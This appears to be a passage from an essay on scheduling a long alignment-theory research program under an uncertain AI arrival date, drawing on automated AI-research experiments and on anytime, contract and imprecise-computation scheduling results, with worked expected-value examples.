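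Taken alone, this suggests a low h, but the comparison was between agents with an idea and agents without one. Each idea took at most eight hours' work, and both groups had read the same survey of earlier research. The survey may have mattered more than the ideas. In a test on sycophancy, removing it reduced the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each figure comes from a single run. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% built on one published technique. People's earlier research did seem to steer the agents, as we would expect from Nesov's argument, but that research consisted of published methods that already worked.

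A starting point can also help for reasons unrelated to its quality. In the April study, Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Prescribing a detailed workflow also hurt their progress badly. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents different human ideas, the variety didn't improve their results. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes running an automated research loop with and without access to one researcher's recorded judgements about what was worth pursuing.

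The closest of these experiments to a test of Nesov's argument appeared in November. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the papers that a published study had built on, asked it for a research idea, and scored the idea by how closely it matched the study's own. When the topic they gave it was as broad as "LLM Reasoning", the agent's best idea for each study scored 0.29 out of 1 on average. The score rose steadily as they narrowed the topic through four levels of detail.

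The rise doesn't show that the agent's ideas got better, because an idea can be good without resembling what people did, and a narrower topic leaves fewer ways to differ. The levels gave the agent a more exact subject but no partial results or records of failed attempts. Si and colleagues also left out purely theoretical papers, which are most like the theorists' work.

A more direct test would use a theory that people have finished but the AI system has never seen. Researchers could give one group of agents the notes from the project's second year, another group the notes from its eleventh, and a third only the original question, then have experts judge how far each group got. If the groups with notes did no better than the group without them, h would be close to zero for that kind of theory. If the second-year notes helped as much as the later ones, most of the benefit would come from the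 early work.

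## Arranging a slow program so that it pays before it is finished

The theorists have some choice about when their work becomes useful, though they cannot choose when transformative AI arrives or how well it will use their notes. They could aim straight for the full theory or first spend a few years on a restricted version that covers only simple AI systems. The payoff curve therefore depends partly on which plan they choose and partly on the subject itself.

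Computer scientists have studied a similar decision since the 1980s, because a robot or a trading program often has to act before it has finished calculating.

### Algorithms that always hold an answer

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, describe a robot that has to identify each object on a conveyor belt before the object reaches the end. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the time available to identify them varies. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but a correct answer that comes too late is useless. They coined the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that gives some answer whenever it is stopped and better answers the longer it runs.

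A procedure that produces nothing until it has run for a fixed time has a binary payoff, unlike one that gives usable results along the way. It does well if the time available hardly varies, because a designer can choose a length that fits, but it often does badly if the time varies a lot. Likewise, a twenty-year research program with nothing to show until the end would make sense if the theorists knew that the deadline was 22 years away, but no single length fits a forecast as wide as Ord's.

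In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein divided these procedures into two types. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment. A contract algorithm takes its running time as an input, plans around it, and may produce nothing useful if it stops early. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) gives the example of a method that fills in a large table of partial solutions and may need all its time to reach the entries that matter. Programmers still use contract algorithms because they are often easier to design and maintain.

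The theorists' program resembles a contract algorithm, whose running time is set in advance. A team that is sure it has twenty years can put off every application until the foundations are finished.

### The doubling construction

Russell and Zilberstein also showed how to build an interruptible system from a contract algorithm. The system runs the algorithm for 1 unit of time, then restarts it with 2, then 4, then 8, and keeps the result of the longest finished run. These runs end at times 1, 3, 7 and 15.

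The worst moment to stop is just before a run ends, because the system has used nearly all of that run's time and has no result from it. Just before time 15, the longest finished run is 4, so the elapsed time is 3.75 times as long as the run that produced the answer. Just before time 31, the longest finished run is 8 and the ratio is 3.875. The ratio gets closer to 4 but never reaches it, so any interruption after the first run yields an answer at least as good as one from a contract algorithm given a quarter of the elapsed time.

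Growth rates other than doubling do worse. If each run is b times as long as the one before, the factor approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 when b is 2 and 4.5 when b is 1.5 or 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved more generally, in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, that no sequence of runs on a single processor can guarantee a factor below 4.

A short proof follows the method of Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*. Let Gₖ be the total time elapsed when run k ends, and assume each run is longer than the last, since a shorter one would add nothing. Just before run k + 1 ends, the longest finished run has length Gₖ − Gₖ₋₁. A guaranteed factor of R therefore requires

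Gₖ₊₁ ≤ R(Gₖ − Gₖ₋₁).

If Pₖ is the ratio Gₖ₊₁/Gₖ, dividing by Gₖ gives Pₖ ≤ R(1 − 1/Pₖ₋₁). For any positive P, 1 − 1/P is at most P/4, so Pₖ ≤ (R/4)Pₖ₋₁. If R were less than 4, Pₖ would shrink by at least a fixed proportion with every run and eventually fall below 1, which is impossible because the total elapsed time always increases.

Bernstein and colleagues extended the result to several processors that run contracts of different lengths in parallel. The best factor falls to about 2.6 with two processors and 1.4 with ten. A funder could copy this by paying several teams to work on versions of different sizes, but ten teams would cost ten times as much per year as one.

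### What doubling would do for the theorists

Suppose the theorists can produce a version of their theory in any number of years, and a version that takes x years is worth x/20 of the full theory. (This example and those below are illustrations, not forecasts.) They make separate attempts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 years, then start the full twenty-year version, which they would finish in year 35. At the running example's arrival rate of 0.1 per year, this plan has an expected value of 0.195, compared with 0.135 for going straight to the full theory. But the chance of completing the full theory before the deadline falls from 13.5% to 3%.

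The plan is attractive only if the small versions are useful enough, because the factor of four guarantees a quarter of the time, which may provide much less than a quarter of the value. If an x-year version is worth (x/20)² instead, a four-year attempt is worth only 4% of the full value, and the whole plan is worth 0.075.

Doubling is also designed for someone who knows nothing about the deadline. A funder who trusts the arrival rate of 0.1 per year can do better than doubling with successive attempts of 5, 12 and 20 years, which are worth 0.225 if value is proportional to length.

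*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a forecast can help without giving up the worst-case guarantee. If the forecast is a single date and is correct, the best possible factor is 2. With a forecast of year 20, the team would time its doubling runs so that a ten-year run ends exactly then. But if the deadline comes slightly early, the longest finished run is only five years and the factor returns to about 4.

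Forecasting the deadline as a probability distribution gives a smaller but less fragile improvement. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that some schedule keeps the guarantee of 4 and also keeps the average deadline to at most about 2.77 times the average length of the longest finished run. If the deadline is ten years away on average, the longest finished run would average at least 3.6 years. For the hardest distribution to plan for, they show that performance declines gradually as the forecast gets worse.

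### Where research differs from an algorithm

A contract algorithm can be set to run for any length of time, but a research problem may have no small version. If Soares is right that parts of alignment theory take 25 years, attempts of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years would all fail, and the next attempt, of 32 years, would end in year 63. A team following this schedule would have about a 0.2% chance of finishing before the deadline, compared with 8% for a team that started the 25-year program at once.

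Small versions may also answer a different question from the full research program. A theory of stable goals is easier to develop for an AI system that cannot rewrite itself than for one that can, but the easier theory is useful at the deadline only if somebody is building systems that cannot rewrite themselves.

In other ways, the construction is too pessimistic about research. It assumes that every run starts from nothing, but a team making its second attempt remembers the first. Bernstein and colleagues note that some algorithms can save information from one run to speed up the next, but leave this extension for later work. If the theorists could reuse everything, versions of size 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 20 would be ready in years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 20. The plan would be worth 0.35, and the full theory would arrive no later than before. Most of the loss from doubling therefore comes from starting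 again, and a team can avoid much of it if its early versions are parts of the final theory.

### A minimum useful result

Another branch of computer science allows less flexibility about when to stop. *Algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 1991) discusses "imprecise computation", in which a system gives an approximate result of acceptable quality if it can't produce the exact one in time. A weather service might work this way by calculating a coarse forecast first, then adding local detail until it has to publish.

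*Fast algorithms for scheduling imprecise computations* (Shih, Liu and Chung, 1989) splits each task into a mandatory part, which the system must complete, and an optional part, which it can leave unfinished. The error in the result is the amount of optional work left undone. The payoff curve therefore has a threshold at the completion of the mandatory part, then rises in proportion to the optional work done.

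The optional part can also be all or nothing. *Imprecise computation model* (2007) uses this version for tasks that have a fast method and a slow one. The mandatory part takes as long as the fast method, and the two parts together take as long as the slow one. A system that stops halfway through the optional part has only the fast method's answer.

Suppose the theorists' mandatory part is a restricted theory worth 0.3 and the rest of the twenty-year program adds 0.7. The table shows the program's expected value at an arrival rate of 0.1.

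| Time to the restricted theory | The rest accrues gradually | The rest pays only on completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 10 years | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Even in the bottom right cell, the program is worth about 50% more than under a binary payoff. Getting the restricted theory five years sooner adds 0.13 if the rest accrues gradually, so the theorists should ask early on what the smallest result is that somebody would use.

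Rushing to a rough result can slow down the work that builds on it. Feng and Liu (1997), in *Algorithms for Scheduling Real-Time Tasks with Input Error and End-to-End Deadlines*, model chains of tasks in which each task uses the previous one's result, and an imprecise result can lengthen both parts of the next task. For example, the theorists might reach their restricted theory in eight years instead of ten by leaving some of its assumptions vague. If clearing up the vagueness then stretches the second half from ten years to fourteen, the whole program takes 22 years instead of 20. The shortcut is worthwhile only if the restricted theory provides more than about 23% of the total value, assuming that the rest comes on completion.

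### The price of a detour

Intermediate results take time to write up, test and turn into something other people can use. Suppose this work lengthens the theorists' program from 20 years to 24. Their chance of finishing before the deadline falls from 13.5% to 9.1%, so under a binary payoff the extra four years reduce the program's expected value by a third.

In return, the longer program earns partial credit. With a share of w, it is worth 0.091 + 0.288w, which exceeds 0.135 when w is more than about 15%. If the original plan already had partial credit, the detour has to increase that share. A program that starts with a share of 20% would need to reach about 36%.

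| Arrival rate per year | Chance of finishing in 20 years | Chance of finishing in 24 years | Partial-credit share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 55% | 49% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 13.5% | 9.1% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 5% |

The detour is easiest to justify when the deadline is likely to be soon, because the theorists then have little chance of finishing anyway and give up little by taking longer. A longer detour requires a larger partial-credit share to justify it. If producing the intermediate results doubled the program's length to forty years, that share would have to be about 52% at the middle rate.

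A detour can improve the theorists' program without making it the better choice. In the two-program example, where the finished theory is worth 100, the engineers' program is worth 22.2 if it has value only when completed. The theory program, made longer by the detour, is worth more than that only when its partial-credit share exceeds about 46%. Between 15% and 46%, the theorists should take the detour, but the funder should still back the engineers.

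The timing of the detour also matters. Suppose all four extra years go into one side result, which adds to the theory's value instead of delivering part of it early. If the theorists produce the side result first, it needs to be worth only 7% as much as the theory to justify the delay. If they start it after ten years of other work, it needs to be worth 18%, because the deadline is more likely to arrive before they finish it.

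All these calculations assume that the theorists know which intermediate results will be useful. Interpretability researchers could test partial results on existing models, but the theorists may have no systems to test theirs on.

### Doing the hardest part first

A different rule for ordering work is to begin with the part most likely to fail. Teller (2016), who runs the "moonshot" laboratory X, illustrates it in *Tackle the Monkey First* with a project to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He says a team should spend no time on the pedestal until it has dealt with the monkey. He expects some people to build the pedestal first anyway, because it gives them something to show the boss.

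Starting with the hard part is good advice for a program with a binary payoff. Suppose the theory has a hard half, which has a 50% chance of proving impossible, and an easy half, which is sure to work. Each half takes ten years, and the theorists learn whether the hard half is possible only at the end of its ten years. They have a 6.8% chance of completing the theory before the deadline in either order. If they start with the hard half and stop if it fails, the funder pays for 7.5 years of work on average, compared with 8.6 if they start with the easy half.

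But if the deadline arrives in year eleven, theorists who started with the easy half have finished it, while those who started with the hard half may have only a solution that nobody can apply yet. If the easy half is worth 20% of the theory by itself and the hard half is worth nothing alone, starting with the easy half raises the program's expected value from 0.068 to 0.128. Starting there yields more per year of work as long as the easy half is worth more than about 3.5% of the theory.

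That low figure depends on the hard half taking ten years to fail. If two years were enough to show that it was impossible, starting with the hard half would save much more work, and the easy half would need to hold about 11% of the value to be worth doing first. The theorists might therefore spend two years testing the hard half, then develop the easy half into something usable, and then finish the hard half.

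In Astro Teller's example of teaching a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal, the pedestal is the easy part, and it is worthless without the trained monkey, however good it looks in a progress report. A funder who pays for intermediate results will tend to get the ones that are easiest to display. Before giving partial credit for a result, the funder could ask who would use it if the program ended that day.
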